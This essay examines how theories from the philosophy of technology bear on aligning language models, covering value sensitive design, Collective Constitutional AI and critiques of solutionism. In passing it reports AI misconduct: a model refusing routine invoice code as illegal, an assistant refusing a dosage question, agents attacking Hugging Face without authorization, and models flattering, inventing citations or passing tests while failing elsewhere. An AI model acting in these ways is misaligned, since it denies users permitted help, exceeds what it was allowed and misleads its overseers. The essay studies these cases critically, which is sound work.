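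Other features of an assistant do fit their account. Two people who ask about the same quarrel may get different advice, so they have no single answer to point to. A company can also rewrite the system prompt overnight, as OpenAI did in April 2025, and users' ratings can influence the next version. This creates a loop like the feed's, but it is slower, and managers decide at each release what to let through. Between releases, statistics on answers from the same weights can still give people something fairly stable to argue about, although few people will see those statistics.

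One could reply to Longo and Coeckelbergh that permanence has only moved from the product to the datasets, equipment and company procedures behind it. The evidence is best for datasets. In a study published in 2026, when the models of 2022 were long out of date, Dubiński and colleagues took the user requests for their "benign" training from the helpfulness data that Anthropic's crowdworkers produced in 2022. Small models trained on the harmlessness half of the same collection learned to refuse questions about African Americans. The villains that Vetter and colleagues found in web text are probably even more durable, since every developer who trains on the web gets them.

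The case for equipment and procedures depends more on inference. Data centers are expensive and few companies can afford pretraining, so the data centers' owners will probably keep making the choices for some time. Procedures may last because staff reuse the instructions and tests that worked for the previous model. But a company can simply decide to drop a dataset or a rule, which is easier than demolishing two hundred overpasses. Equipment and procedures last through habit and cost, two of the forces Winner named, much more than through physical form.

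### What each tradition has to revise

Winner's approach holds up best without the assumption that a technology's introduction is the one decisive moment. Each release of a model is a chance to revise some choices, such as its tone, while others, such as its training texts, stay mostly the same. The political question is then who may revise which choices. For example, the company that writes a product's system prompt can change it, but nearly all of the product's users cannot.

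Value sensitive design translates a value into a technical requirement and expects the finished system to meet it. *LLM Use for Mental Health* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach to study what people say online about chatbots and mental health. It points out that conventional software can encode a value deterministically, whereas a language model represents it only probabilistically. A requirement such as "respects privacy" would have to become a rate, stated along with the circumstances in which that rate holds. Van de Poel's test for embodied values needs the same qualification, because a model can meet it on ordinary questions and fail it when a cue appears. It is then unclear which values the model as a whole embodies.

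A model that disputes correct arithmetic serves nobody's interest, so Feenberg's theory needs some way to tell a technical code from an accident. As with flattery, the best evidence may be whether the company keeps the behavior once it knows about it. His hopes for public pressure also face a new difficulty, because people can't see whether a model has been fixed the way passengers could see that a steamboat had a safety valve. A company can sincerely announce that it has retrained a model and show good test results while the old behavior remains under conditions nobody tested.

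Akrich looked for the user whom designers had imagined, but nobody may have imagined the user in a learned script. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused a routine request for a purchasing function in a web program, apparently because the request contained words like "invoice" and "voucher", and warned the programmer that the request was dangerous and probably illegal. The refusal cast the programmer as a thief, though probably nobody at Anthropic had written that role for people who work on invoices. To find such scripts, an analyst has to change details that shouldn't matter, such as the vocabulary or formality of a request, and check whether the user's role changes too.

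## Value sensitive design as a procedure for alignment

Value sensitive design gives developers the most detailed procedure of the four traditions. Batya Friedman and David Hendry set it out in their book *Value Sensitive Design*, and Kwon and colleagues cite a review that found more than 200 papers using it. Its founders had in mind software whose behavior programmers write down. Developers of a language model can follow most of the steps, but at one point they have to rely on training, where the procedure gives them little help.

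### From values to requirements

Designers begin by identifying whom the system will affect. Direct stakeholders use the system, while indirect stakeholders are affected by it without using it, as patients are by a hospital's records software. Designers then carry out the conceptual, empirical and technical investigations with both groups in mind, asking what each value means in this setting, what the stakeholders think and do, and which mechanisms would help. Interviews are important because stakeholders may mean something different by "privacy" than the designers do.

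This work usually reveals value tensions, where improving a design for one value makes it worse for another. Friedman and Hendry do not treat a tension as a reason to pick one value and drop the other. In one of their techniques, value dams and flows, designers rule out features that even a few stakeholders strongly oppose, then favor those that many people welcome.

An engineer cannot build "privacy" directly, so in 2013 van de Poel proposed a hierarchy with three levels: general values at the top, norms (what the design should achieve or avoid) in the middle, and specific design requirements at the bottom. Each norm makes a value more specific and exists for the sake of that value, and each requirement relates to a norm in the same way.

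*Mapping value sensitive design onto AI for social good principles* (Umbrello and van de Poel, 2021) applies the hierarchy to a German app that collected health data during the COVID-19 pandemic. The value is avoiding harm, and one norm that serves it is protecting users' privacy. Requirements that would serve this norm include replacing names with pseudonyms, storing data on the phone and deleting it after a set time. The norm does not entail these requirements, so another team could accept it and choose different ones. Writing the levels down lets critics say which step they reject.

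### Changes for systems that learn

Umbrello and van de Poel think machine learning makes this translation less reliable. They imagine a tax office that trains a neural network to pick out returns for closer inspection. To avoid bias, the designers leave out ethnicity, and then postal codes, which can stand in for it. The network could still behave as if it followed a biased rule that nobody wrote and nobody can easily find by inspecting it. The designers could reduce the risk by training the network for fairness as well as for catching fraud, but they could not be sure of the result in advance.

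Umbrello and van de Poel extend value sensitive design to an AI system's whole life. Designers repeat four phases as needed: analyzing the context, identifying values, formulating requirements, and building and testing prototypes. Testing continues after release, and designers begin another round if they find harmful effects. Umbrello and van de Poel recommend starting with very small trials and enlarging them step by step, much as researchers do with new drugs, because nobody can reliably predict how people will behave around a system. For example, a contact-tracing app might give people a false sense of safety and make them less careful about keeping their distance.

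They also distinguish values that a design should promote from values that it must respect. Designers treat a promoted value, such as public health, as a criterion to satisfy as far as possible, and a respected value, such as human autonomy, as a limit that any acceptable design must stay within.

This distinction is useful for alignment because preference tuning suits promoted values better than requirements that must hold in every case. A reward is a single number, so a large enough gain in helpfulness can make up for a loss of privacy. Developers would do better to enforce such requirements in ordinary code, or to test for them and refuse to release a model that fails.

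### An illustration: a school's homework assistant

In a hypothetical case, a secondary school wants to buy a homework assistant that a company builds on a general language model. The direct stakeholders are the pupils who ask for help and the teachers who receive reports on their progress. The indirect stakeholders include parents, siblings mentioned in pupils' messages, classmates who don't use the assistant, and the school counselor, who will have to deal with any alarms.

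The designers find a tension between a pupil's privacy and a teacher's oversight. In interviews, several pupils say they would stop asking basic questions if their teacher could read them. Teachers say they need to know what the class hasn't understood, and they worry about missing a pupil in danger. Conceptual work narrows the disagreement by showing that the pupils mostly want to hide who asked a question, while the teachers are mostly interested in what the questions are about. A technical investigation then shows that the company's software can count questions by topic without showing names.

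| Value | Norm | Requirement | Means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Teachers don't read individual pupils' questions | Reports show only topics that at least five pupils asked about | Code |
| Oversight | Teachers learn what the class finds hard | Reports rank those topics by how many pupils needed help | Code |
| Privacy | Pupils know who can read their messages | The assistant explains this truthfully and never promises secrecy | Training |
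| Welfare | A pupil in danger reaches an adult | The assistant urges the pupil to see the counselor, who receives only the relevant message | Training and code |

For the norm that pupils should know who can read their messages, the company's writers next compose several hundred example conversations. In some, a pupil asks whether the teacher will see a question, and the assistant explains that teachers get a report without names and that the counselor may see a message about serious danger. In others, a pupil who wants help with an essay begins to describe trouble at home, and the assistant explains the rule before the pupil says more. The writers also include many ordinary homework requests with no mention of privacy, so that the model does not learn to add a privacy warning to every reply.

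Under the rating instructions, raters should prefer the answer that correctly explains who can read the conversation. They should mark down any answer that promises secrecy, however kind it sounds, or asks about a pupil's private life when the homework doesn't call for it. Without these instructions, many raters would probably prefer an answer that assures an upset child that nobody will ever know.

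The company tests the assistant on new messages that include slang, spelling mistakes and the other languages pupils speak at home. If the assistant makes no false promise of secrecy in n independent tests, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level. A perfect result in 300 tests is therefore compatible with a failure rate of 1%, which could mean 20 false promises a year if pupils raise the matter 2,000 times. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 tests without a failure, and it would still apply only to messages like those in the tests.

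### Where a requirement may fail to become a disposition

The trained model may not meet the requirement about secrecy even if the training material does. *From design intentions to critical practice* (Pozzi and Tacq, 2024) describes value sensitive design as moving from intended ethical effects to technical specifications that should achieve them. The specification for the weekly report describes what the software will do, but the examples and rating instructions for the assistant's answers describe only what the company hopes the model will learn from them.

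The school's assistant could instead learn to explain the privacy rule when a pupil asks about Anne Frank's diary, because the word "diary" appeared in the examples about secrets. It might also state the rule correctly to a calm pupil but promise secrecy to a distressed one, because raters elsewhere in its training rewarded comforting answers.

The literature on value sensitive design offers little guidance on this step. *Positive AI* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2024) cites a critical review, also co-written by Sadek, that found a lack of precise instructions for embedding values in AI. Training on written principles does not solve this problem by itself. *C3AI* (2025) reports that researchers had not yet investigated how closely a model trained on a constitution follows any particular principle in it. It also cites earlier work in which a few general principles were enough to make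 an assistant relatively harmless, while specific principles helped to steer its behavior in finer detail. If that holds for schools, telling the model to respect privacy would not be enough, and the company would need a principle about promising secrecy.

The company can avoid some of the risk by meeting some requirements outside the model. For example, a permanent notice above the text box can list who may read the conversation, and it will appear for every pupil whatever the model has learned. The model must still be trained to recognize when a pupil is about to confide something and to respond suitably, because code cannot do this.

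Before the first trial, the school writes down which results would make it change the design or end the contract. It then tries the assistant in one class, then in one year group, and then in the whole school. It schedules reviews after the first month and at the end of each term. At each review, it surveys pupils, asks the counselor how many alarms were false, and checks whether struggling pupils have stopped using the assistant. It also repeats the tests whenever the company changes the underlying model, since the new model may lack behavior the old one was trained to have.

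Some of the best changes may be made outside the model. Van der Maden and colleagues suggest that schools could write new guidelines for using ChatGPT in courses instead of relying on a model that refuses to help pupils cheat. Similarly, a teacher who asks the class each Friday what was difficult might not need a report from the assistant.

### Collective Constitutional AI

Nobody seems to have carried out the whole procedure for a large language model and published the results. Researchers have tried parts of it, and the best-documented attempt is Collective Constitutional AI, an experiment that Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project ran in 2023. According to Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023), the invitation to participants was "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!"

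For *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Liao and colleagues recruited 1,002 American adults who roughly matched the population in age, gender, income and region and had at least heard of generative AI. The participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements and add their own. The researchers supplied 21 initial statements, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's existing constitution. Each participant had to vote on at least 30 statements before adding one. Together they contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, and moderation reduced the statements to 275.

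The researchers did not simply keep whatever most people liked. Software sorted participants into two opinion groups according to how they voted. For each statement, the researchers multiplied the groups' rates of agreement:

score = (share of group A that agrees) × (share of group B that agrees)

They took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, as many as in Anthropic's constitution. This put the cutoff at about 0.72, so a statement passed if about 85% of each group agreed with it. A statement with 95% agreement in one group and 55% in the other would score only 0.52 and fail, even if the first group were twice as large and about 82% of all participants therefore agreed.

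Caputo objects that the process is a kind of majority rule, in which the principles that most participants choose govern everyone. The formula partly meets this objection, since a large group cannot outvote a smaller one whose members vote alike. But it does not protect a minority spread across both groups. Suppose a tenth of each group depends on a screen reader, and these participants all reject a statement that everyone else accepts. The score is 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81, and the statement passes. Value dams would handle this case better, because designers would treat strong opposition from a few affected people as a reason to stop.

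Staff then merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions for choosing between answers. For example, "AI should be respectful" became an instruction to choose the most respectful response. About half of the ideas in the public constitution overlapped with Anthropic's. The public constitution put more weight on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities, and it described good behavior more often than bad behavior to avoid.

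The researchers trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same, including the other data, the settings and the random seeds. This makes the experiment a much better test than a comparison of two commercial models. Some of the results were as follows:

| Measure | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge test | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics test | 85.6% | 85.2% |
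| Helpfulness rating | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Social bias, nine categories | Lower in all nine | Higher in all nine |
| Match with Americans' political opinions | 2 to 3 points lower for every group | Higher for every group |

The raters' harm scores for the two models differed by 22 points, which corresponds to one model winning about 53% of comparisons. Huang and colleagues call the score harmfulness in one place and harmlessness in another, so it is unclear which model did better. The lower match with political opinion probably does not reflect a change in politics, since the model trained on the public constitution declined to give an opinion more often.

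The two models also answered some questions differently. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the model with the public constitution explained the evidence that it was real. When asked about legalizing murder, it argued against the idea. The other model declined to answer either question. The researchers had designed these questions to bring out differences, so the examples are weak evidence of how often the models would differ in ordinary use.

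Changing the constitution therefore changed the model's behavior, at least in this pair of models. It is harder to say whether public participation did. The public's votes produced a different constitution, but the model would have come out the same if Anthropic's staff had written that text themselves. Huang and colleagues also acknowledge that they had no direct measure of whether either model followed its principles. They could have tested this more directly by showing participants unlabeled answers from both models and asking which ones followed the principles they had voted for. The experiment is also old by the standards of the field. Its models had the same size and design as Claude Instant 1.2, which Anthropic has long since replaced.

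### Learning principles from people's reasons

Voting on statements tends to produce general rules. In *Beyond Preferences*, Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026) also wanted to capture the more particular concerns that people have when they compare two answers, which the comparison alone does not reveal. In one example, a user tells an assistant that there is a "flurk" in their "glooben". Both answers politely ask what this means. The annotator preferred the longer one and wrote that the shorter one seemed snarky and dismissive because it asked the user to rephrase in English. Without that explanation, the choice could be mistaken for a preference for detail.

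Bell and colleagues used a language model to turn such reasons into principles, group similar ones and summarize each group. They kept the principles that best predicted annotators' choices, then added principles from a separate survey in which people described how AI should behave in general. Concerns about fairness appeared in 11.5% of the survey responses but only 0.7% of the reasons for preferring an answer. Concerns about safety appeared in 10.7% and 2.5%, respectively. People who compare everyday answers seldom mention dangers that those answers don't raise.

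Bell and colleagues compared their ten principles with ten that an older method had inferred from the choices alone. Of 51 people who saw both lists, 40 preferred the new one for governing AI in the United States, 10 preferred the old one and one had no preference. Another 50 people judged the principles one at a time, without seeing the whole lists. They showed no significant preference on most measures, and they rated the older method's principles higher on fairness. The researchers infer that people judge a constitution as a whole, which is a reason not to assemble one from separate votes on single statements.

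The researchers also trained a version of Mistral 7B, a small open model, on each list. The two versions did about equally well on tests of knowledge and social bias. On 100 prompts designed to provoke bad answers, they found harmful or violent suggestions in 11% of answers from the model trained on the new list and 37% of answers from the other.

That difference is large, but it may have little to do with the use of people's reasons. All ten of the older method's principles were about qualities such as clarity, structure and detail. During training, another model compared pairs of answers to dangerous requests according to one principle picked at random. If the principle called for a detailed, well-explained answer, the model could choose the more detailed instructions for doing harm. The new list had a principle against false or harmful information, and almost any list with one might have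 produced a similar improvement. A fairer comparison would have given both methods the survey responses.

Bell and colleagues took the reasons and survey responses from existing datasets, so the people who provided them also had no say in the result. They say that the method produces only candidate principles, which stakeholders should discuss and ratify before anyone trains a model for real use. The researchers did not test a way for stakeholders to do this.

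### Workshops on alignment during use

Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Constructing Alignment*, asked users how they would like to shape an assistant while using it. They recruited 12 researchers from various disciplines who used language models in their work. For two weeks the participants kept diaries of moments when an answer didn't fit the situation. They then met in four workshops of about three hours each, where they discussed which values had been at risk and sketched tools that might help.

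The diaries contained problems that a vote on general principles would be unlikely to reveal. One participant asked for publications on movements against slavery and got mostly American material. Another was planning research with people who had mental health problems, and the model suggested that excluding anyone in crisis would conflict with her approach. Values rarely came up explicitly but became visible when something went wrong, much as Akrich and Latour thought a design's demands become visible in a crisis.

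Participants proposed a world map showing which regions an answer drew on, sliders for balancing competing values, and a daily limit on use. Some thought the right response was sometimes not to use the model. One said she didn't know any techniques for writing better prompts and wasn't interested in learning them. Her comment is a reason to be wary of making users responsible for fixing problems.

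No model changed as a result of these workshops. Arzberger and colleagues warn that participation may become "performative rather than effective" without a way to turn users' input into changes in a model. They think existing techniques could do this, for example by connecting a slider to the model's internal activity, but they did not build such a tool. Their sample was also small and came from their own academic networks, so the study is better evidence about how to discover values than about which values users hold.

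### Which values should win

The philosopher Noëmi Manders-Huits objected in 2011 that value sensitive design has no ethical theory for deciding between conflicting values. Designers can find out what stakeholders care about, but that does not settle what a design ought to do. If most parents at the school want full transcripts of their children's conversations and most pupils object, more interviews would help designers understand the disagreement but not resolve it.

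Umbrello and van de Poel accept part of this. They note that what stakeholders value may not always be ethically important, and they describe choosing values as partly a moral judgment, not only an empirical finding. Treating some values as limits also helps, because it rules out certain compromises in advance. But someone still has to decide that a pupil's privacy is a limit and a parent's curiosity is not. The designers could argue that pupils bear most of the burden of being watched, and that a report without names gives teachers most of what they need. This is a good argument, but it comes from ethics, and the procedure only gives the designers an occasion to make it.

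The experiment with the public constitution mostly avoided the problem. The researchers kept only statements that both groups supported, so they dropped the subjects on which people disagreed, where a model may need guidance most. The remaining principles can also conflict, and Huang and colleagues say they left such trade-offs to the model. An assistant that has to be both honest and kind, for example, will strike a balance that no participant voted on.

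### Whose list of values

Friedman and her colleagues proposed 13 values for designers of information systems to consider. Four concern people's control over their own affairs: privacy, autonomy, informed consent and property. Five concern how a system and its makers treat people: fairness, accountability, trust, courtesy and ease of use for everyone. The other four are welfare, calmness, identity and care for the environment. Alan Borning, who helped develop value sensitive design, and Michael Muller later argued that designers should tone down claims about universal values and pay more attention to what people value in a particular setting.

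Kwon and colleagues' study of prayer supports them. Before showing anyone a design, they asked eight Korean Christians to keep diaries of their prayers for two weeks, and found four central values: authenticity, self-improvement, serenity and community. Serenity is close to calmness, but the other three have no obvious place among the 13. Li and colleagues instead started with a fixed list of 12 values from this literature and used it to sort social media posts about chatbots and mental health. A fixed list makes it possible to compare tens of thousands of posts, but it is poorly suited to discovering values that aren't on it. The same problem arises with the school's assistant, because the school bought it to help with learning, which isn't on the original list.

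One can reply that people forget things too. Umbrello and van de Poel point out that stakeholders may not mention an important value, and that designers may overlook an important group of stakeholders. They recommend combining a list of values made for AI with open questions. Their own starting list of human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability comes from an EU expert group, so others could question its origin too. A list does little harm as a reminder, but it becomes parochial when designers use it to decide which answers count.

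### A model for everyone

A company that trains a general-purpose model can't name its stakeholders as the school can, because the same model may help pupils, nurses, novelists and people who write malicious software, and it affects many others who never use it. Huang and colleagues dealt with this by openly choosing one public, American adults, and they acknowledge that their sample was small and not globally representative. But people in other countries would also have used the resulting model if Anthropic had released it.

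A more practical reply is to apply the procedure separately to each kind of use. Schools, hospitals and banks can each identify the people they affect and write requirements for their own service. This works for whatever a system prompt, a filter or further training can change, but less well for dispositions that every service inherits, such as a tendency to flatter. A school can test for these but usually can't retrain the underlying model. The company that trains the model would have to consult people affected by many kinds of use about them, and it could start with those whom a bad answer would hurt most.

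### When consultation changes nothing

A company can also consult people and then do what it had already planned. But some demands go unmet simply because the chosen technique can't implement them. In the public constitution project, moderators removed a statement that AI should report illegal activity, because no principle for comparing answers could give the model the means to report anything. The decision was technically sound, but a participant who wanted a duty to report was asking for a change in how the company runs its service, and the process had no way to handle that request.

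Public protest after a release can sometimes force such a change, though by then a pupil may already have confided in the assistant. Publishing the data and code behind a decision helps earlier. Huang and colleagues released the anonymized votes and the code they used to build the constitution, so an outsider can apply a different cutoff and see which principles would have been included. Few companies let the public check a decision about model behavior so closely.

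Organizers can also commit in advance to what a consultation can change, and explain publicly why they reject any proposal. The strongest commitment is to stop the project if the result is bad enough. A school can make that commitment more easily than a company that has already paid to train the model, because the school can still decide not to buy the assistant.

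## When a value conflict is treated as a technical problem

In his 2013 book *To Save Everything, Click Here*, Evgeny Morozov, a writer on technology and politics, attacked solutionism, the habit of treating a social or political question as a problem that has a technical solution. In his view, technologists tend to skip the option of not using a technology, as when a school decides against a homework assistant. Critics of alignment similarly charge that developers treat disagreements about values as though better training could settle them.

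### Morozov's complaint

Morozov borrowed the word "solutionism" from architecture and urban planning, where critics use it for grand, narrow-minded answers to complicated and contentious problems. In an excerpt from the book in the Canadian magazine Policy Options, he quotes the design theorist Michael Dobbins, who says solutionism reaches "for the answer before the questions have been fully asked". Morozov accepts that the solutions often work, but he objects that people redefine the problem to fit the solution. For example, the online education company Coursera graded students' work by averaging the marks given by five random classmates. That solves the problem of grading cheaply, but the president of Williams College objected that it was not equivalent to a professor's detailed response. Morozov also thinks some supposed problems, such as ambiguity in politics, can be virtues.

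Evgeny Morozov denies advocating inaction. He accepts that climate change and obesity demand an urgent response, but he does not think urgency makes every technical fix legitimate. In a 2013 interview with the anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll, *The Folly of Technological Solutionism*, he complained that lawyers and philosophers who discuss the ethics of algorithms ask how to build an ethical algorithm but never whether to build the algorithm at all.

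Morozov conceded to Schüll that solutionism is part of ordinary problem solving. He also admitted that he locks his phone and internet cable in a timed safe so that he can write, a private fix that does nothing about the companies competing for his attention. Schüll had spent time with people who track their own habits and health, and she found them more thoughtful than the manifestos he had quoted against them. Critics who judge alignment by its papers and company announcements similarly risk underestimating the people who work on it.

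In his 2024 essay for Boston Review, Morozov traced the habit to the beginnings of AI. The General Problem Solver, a program from 1957, worked best when the goal was clear and the rules were fixed, and he thinks the field came to treat all intelligence as the pursuit of goals. Preference tuning fits this description because developers train the model to raise a score. Morozov doesn't reject the results, though, and he used ChatGPT to build an app in less than an afternoon that writes him stories for learning languages.

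### The formalism trap

Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) made the complaint more precise for research on fair machine learning in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, which describes five traps. In the framing trap, designers test a model but ignore the people who act on its output, such as a judge who follows a risk score only some of the time. In the portability trap, they reuse a tool in a setting where its assumptions fail, and in the ripple effect trap, they overlook how a tool changes the institution around it. The other two are the most relevant to alignment. In the formalism trap, designers treat a mathematical definition as the full meaning of a contested idea. In the solutionism trap, they don't consider that the best answer may involve no technology.

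Their main example of formalism is COMPAS, software that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Journalists at ProPublica called it unfair because its error rates differed by race. Its maker, Northpointe, called it fair because it was equally accurate for both groups. Some invented numbers show how both could be right:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 100 | 100 |
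| Commit another crime | 50 | 20 |
| Software rates as high risk | 50 | 20 |
| Rated high risk and commit another crime | 40 | 16 |
| Rated high risk but do not | 10 | 4 |

In both groups, 80% of high-risk ratings are correct, and the software finds 80% of future offenders. But it wrongly rates 10 of the 50 harmless people in the first group as high risk (20%), and only 4 of the 80 in the second (5%). As long as the groups offend at different rates and the software makes mistakes, no adjustment can make all of these rates equal. Mathematics can show that a choice is necessary, but Selbst and colleagues say the choice itself has to come from the social context. They suggest that wrongful high-risk ratings may matter most in a criminal court, because these ratings keep people locked up.

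A well-chosen metric can still leave out part of what fairness means. Firing someone because of their race is illegal, while firing the same person for another reason may be legal, though the outcome is the same. The meaning of fairness also changes as people campaign, legislate and go to court. Selbst and colleagues therefore think that whoever settles a contested definition in code takes a side, and that doing so without a transparent process violates democratic ideals.

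They also warn of rhetorical closure, a term from the sociology of technology for when people declare a problem solved and move on, sometimes after redefining it to match a solution they already have. They don't reject mathematical definitions, but they recommend asking which group's problem each one solves.

De Troya, Kernahan and colleagues (2025), in *Misabstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, add that simplification is unavoidable. A data scientist and a caseworker at an employment office could not coordinate without simplified accounts of each other's work. Designers still make a political choice when they decide what to leave out, but it may be a good one. A critic who objects that a reward model reduces values to a number therefore also has to say what the number omits and who is worse off as a result.

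### The charge against alignment

The version aimed at alignment has four steps:

1. People disagree about values, and more information would not end every disagreement.
2. Training needs a target, and the target settles how the model responds to contested questions.
3. When a company calls the result "aligned with human values", it hides the fact that somebody chose among those values.
4. People who might have contested the choice take it for a technical result, so the matter leaves politics.

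In *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, Schuster and Kilov (2025) point out that two dermatologists who disagree about a mole can order a biopsy, while two ethicists who disagree have no comparable test. A developer can train a model to present several views of a contested question, but that still means choosing a target for training.

Some evidence for the third step comes from research by Buyl and colleagues that Razeghi describes. They sorted preference data by whether the stated principles agreed on the better answer, conflicted, or didn't settle the matter. In a large part of the data the principles conflicted or didn't settle the matter, so the rater had to decide. Raters also disagreed in cases where the principles agreed. Because the data records only which answer the rater chose, an outsider can't see which principle the rater set aside. Buyl and colleagues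 call the resulting false impression of principle "alignment-washing". A company can avoid it by publishing more, as OpenAI's researchers did with InstructGPT.

The fourth step is the weakest, because legislators, presidents and angry users have argued in public about what ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok should say, however the companies described those choices. Choices that are hard to notice, such as the value of β or which answers raters compare, are much more likely to escape political debate.

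### What the critics add

Smart and colleagues found that researchers in the field often leave "values" undefined. In *Helpful, harmless, honest?*, Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues (2025) examine the consequences of leaving the goals of training undefined. Anthropic's researchers chose "helpful, honest, and harmless" partly because the words were simple and memorable. They warned that anyone who deployed a model would have to take responsibility for how alignment was defined. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai's team let the raters decide most of what the words meant, because it wanted to evaluate a training technique, not write a code of ethics. That reason did not apply to the developers who later trained models on the data.

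Constitutional AI had a similar gap. Its instructions were to choose the less harmful of two answers, the one that a "wise, ethical, polite, and friendly person" would more likely give. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues object that these qualities can conflict. With the unpaid loan, for instance, the wise advice may not be polite. They also point out that much harm arises only when people act on an answer, which a rater comparing two texts can't observe. Refusing to answer can also do harm if it suggests that a minority is an unfit subject for conversation.

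Recruiting raters from more countries would help less than one might expect, because paid raters may give the judgments they think a mostly American employer wants. Values also change over time, and a developer must decide which changes justify retraining.

Their objection about honesty is different. A model may write "I'm not sure" because those words are likely in that context, and they argue that the words don't show how confident the model is, since language models can't introspect. They mostly assert that inability rather than argue for it. Even if they are right, nobody defends the resulting defect, and testers can measure it by checking whether claims a model makes with 80% confidence are true 80% of the time.

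Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues draw on *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which one of them, Roel Dobbe, wrote with Thomas Krendl Gilbert and Yonatan Mintz, for the point that developers often build high-stakes systems without a principled way to determine what safety requires. On this view, any definition of safety calls for deliberation about the politics of development and the setting in which people will use the system. The criticism that value conflicts are treated as technical problems thus applies to safety too, although "safety" sounds more technical than "fairness" or "values".

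Some technical researchers agree with part of this, so a critic can't fairly say that the whole field has missed the issue. In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), Casper, Davies and colleagues describe the question of whose values go into a model as a fundamental problem. Citing Dobbe's paper, they say that researchers must confront the basic choices behind any approach to alignment, including who controls it.

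Arzberger and colleagues stress the situation in which people use a model. According to Smart and colleagues, Arzberger's group argued in 2024 that universal descriptions of human values obscure which values a system should follow, given how varied its uses are. In the group's later diary study, which supports this, researchers objected to answers because of what their projects needed.

### Three replies from developers

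A developer can answer that some choice is unavoidable, as it is with the rule for combining raters' judgments. When a person asks about abortion, a model can argue for one side, summarize both or decline, and even declining reflects a view of what an assistant should do for its users. This is a good reply to anyone who demands that a model take no side. But it doesn't answer Morozov, because it assumes that the model is already in use, and a court, for example, can decide not to use one for sentencing.

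The choice matters more at scale. Schuster and Kilov observe that human decisions vary from person to person, so someone whom one official treats badly may do better with another. A model can apply the same rule everywhere, which turns occasional bad luck into a systematic disadvantage. The same consistency could also remove arbitrary differences, such as a student's grade depending on who marks the exam. Schuster and Kilov think giving up that benefit would be hard to justify if everyone affected had good reason to accept the rule.

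Developers also need technical control, whatever the political decision. If a legislature, after debate, required assistants to give the main arguments on both sides of the abortion issue, developers would still have to train a model to do this for an angry user, in Polish, at the end of a long conversation. The experiments on conditional misalignment suggest that a model could easily pass the official test and still fail that user. But the value of technical control depends on what it is used for. Schuster and Kilov give the example of a surveillance system that works perfectly for a government hunting dissidents.

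Finally, some failures involve no conflict of values. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test without OpenAI's authorization. A public debate about whose values the agents should have would not have prevented this, because the people running the test didn't want the attack either. People disagree later, about how much risk of another attack is acceptable and who may decide to continue such tests.

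### A test for sorting disputes

These replies suggest asking, about any complaint, whether the dispute would remain if the model did exactly what its developer intended. If not, the problem is a technical failure. Otherwise, people disagree with the intention, and better training can't settle that disagreement.

Suppose a company wants its model to summarize the main arguments about abortion fairly, and the model does so every time. Someone who believes that abortion kills a child may still object that the model treats killing as an open question, and someone who regards abortion as a basic right may object that it treats her freedom as an open question. The dispute remains, so the charge of solutionism is justified if the company presents its policy as a technical achievement. The company could instead say that it chose balance, explain why, and accept that people will contest the choice.

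Suppose an assistant cites a nonexistent court case in a legal argument. The developer intended it to cite real cases, and if it cited only those, neither the lawyer nor anyone else would object. It would be a mistake to call this a political problem, and a consultation about it would waste people's time.

People's preferences may still be part of why a model invents citations. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues cite experiments in which raters preferred answers with factual errors to answers that were too short or ungrammatical. A developer who trains on such ratings may be rewarding confident invention. But the raters didn't want false citations, and once the developer discovers the pattern, the remedy is to check facts separately. The test classifies disputes by what would resolve them, regardless of what caused the behavior.

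The third case could be a technical error or a value conflict. An anxious parent asks how much of a common painkiller an adult can safely take in a day, and the assistant refuses to discuss it. Perhaps the developer intended it to give the limit printed on the packet, but the model reacted to the word "overdose" in the message. Then the refusal is an error, and fixing it satisfies the parent. But the developer may have intended the refusal because a few of the people who ask are thinking of harming themselves. In that case the model worked as planned, and the dispute over whether it should answer remains.

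Suppose 10,000 people ask, 20 of whom are at risk, and a filter estimates the danger from the wording of each message. The developer might have these options (the numbers are again invented):

| Setting | Refuses people at risk | Refuses other people |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 5 of 20 | 100 of 9,980 |
| Strict | 15 of 20 | 2,000 of 9,980 |
| Strict, with a better filter | 15 of 20 | 400 of 9,980 |

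Moving from the lenient setting to the strict one withholds the answer from ten more people at risk and from 1,900 others, or 190 for each person at risk. With the better filter, the same move withholds it from only 300 others, or 30 for each. The better filter makes the conflict much smaller, and a critic who dismissed it as solutionism would be dismissing something that helps 1,600 people. But improving the filter doesn't settle whether withholding the answer from one person at risk justifies withholding it from 30 others. A doctor could add evidence on whether refusing protects anyone, given that the limit is on the packet, or whether an answer that includes a crisis line number would do more good. That evidence might persuade everyone, but if it doesn't, somebody has to weigh one group against the other.

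The test works only if the developer's intention is reasonably clear. If the developer says only that the assistant should be harmless, nobody can tell how a harmless assistant would handle the painkiller question. This is the vagueness that Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues criticize, and the developer has to say what it wants before anyone can apply the test.

Real models also never do exactly what their developers intend. People may agree that invented citations are bad but disagree about how rare they must be before a court or hospital uses the model. The company saves money by releasing the model early, while the client of a careless lawyer is harmed by its errors. Deciding how much failure to tolerate can therefore be a political question, even when the failure itself is technical.

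### Settling what remains

Schuster and Kilov doubt that current methods can settle the remaining disputes, even if the public writes the principles. They imagine citizens who vote on the principles and training examples for a system that advises judges. The trained system recommends long prison sentences for minor drug offenses. The citizens could not have predicted this from the principles they chose, and they can't fully understand how the system reached it. Their vote therefore gives them little reason to accept the recommendation.

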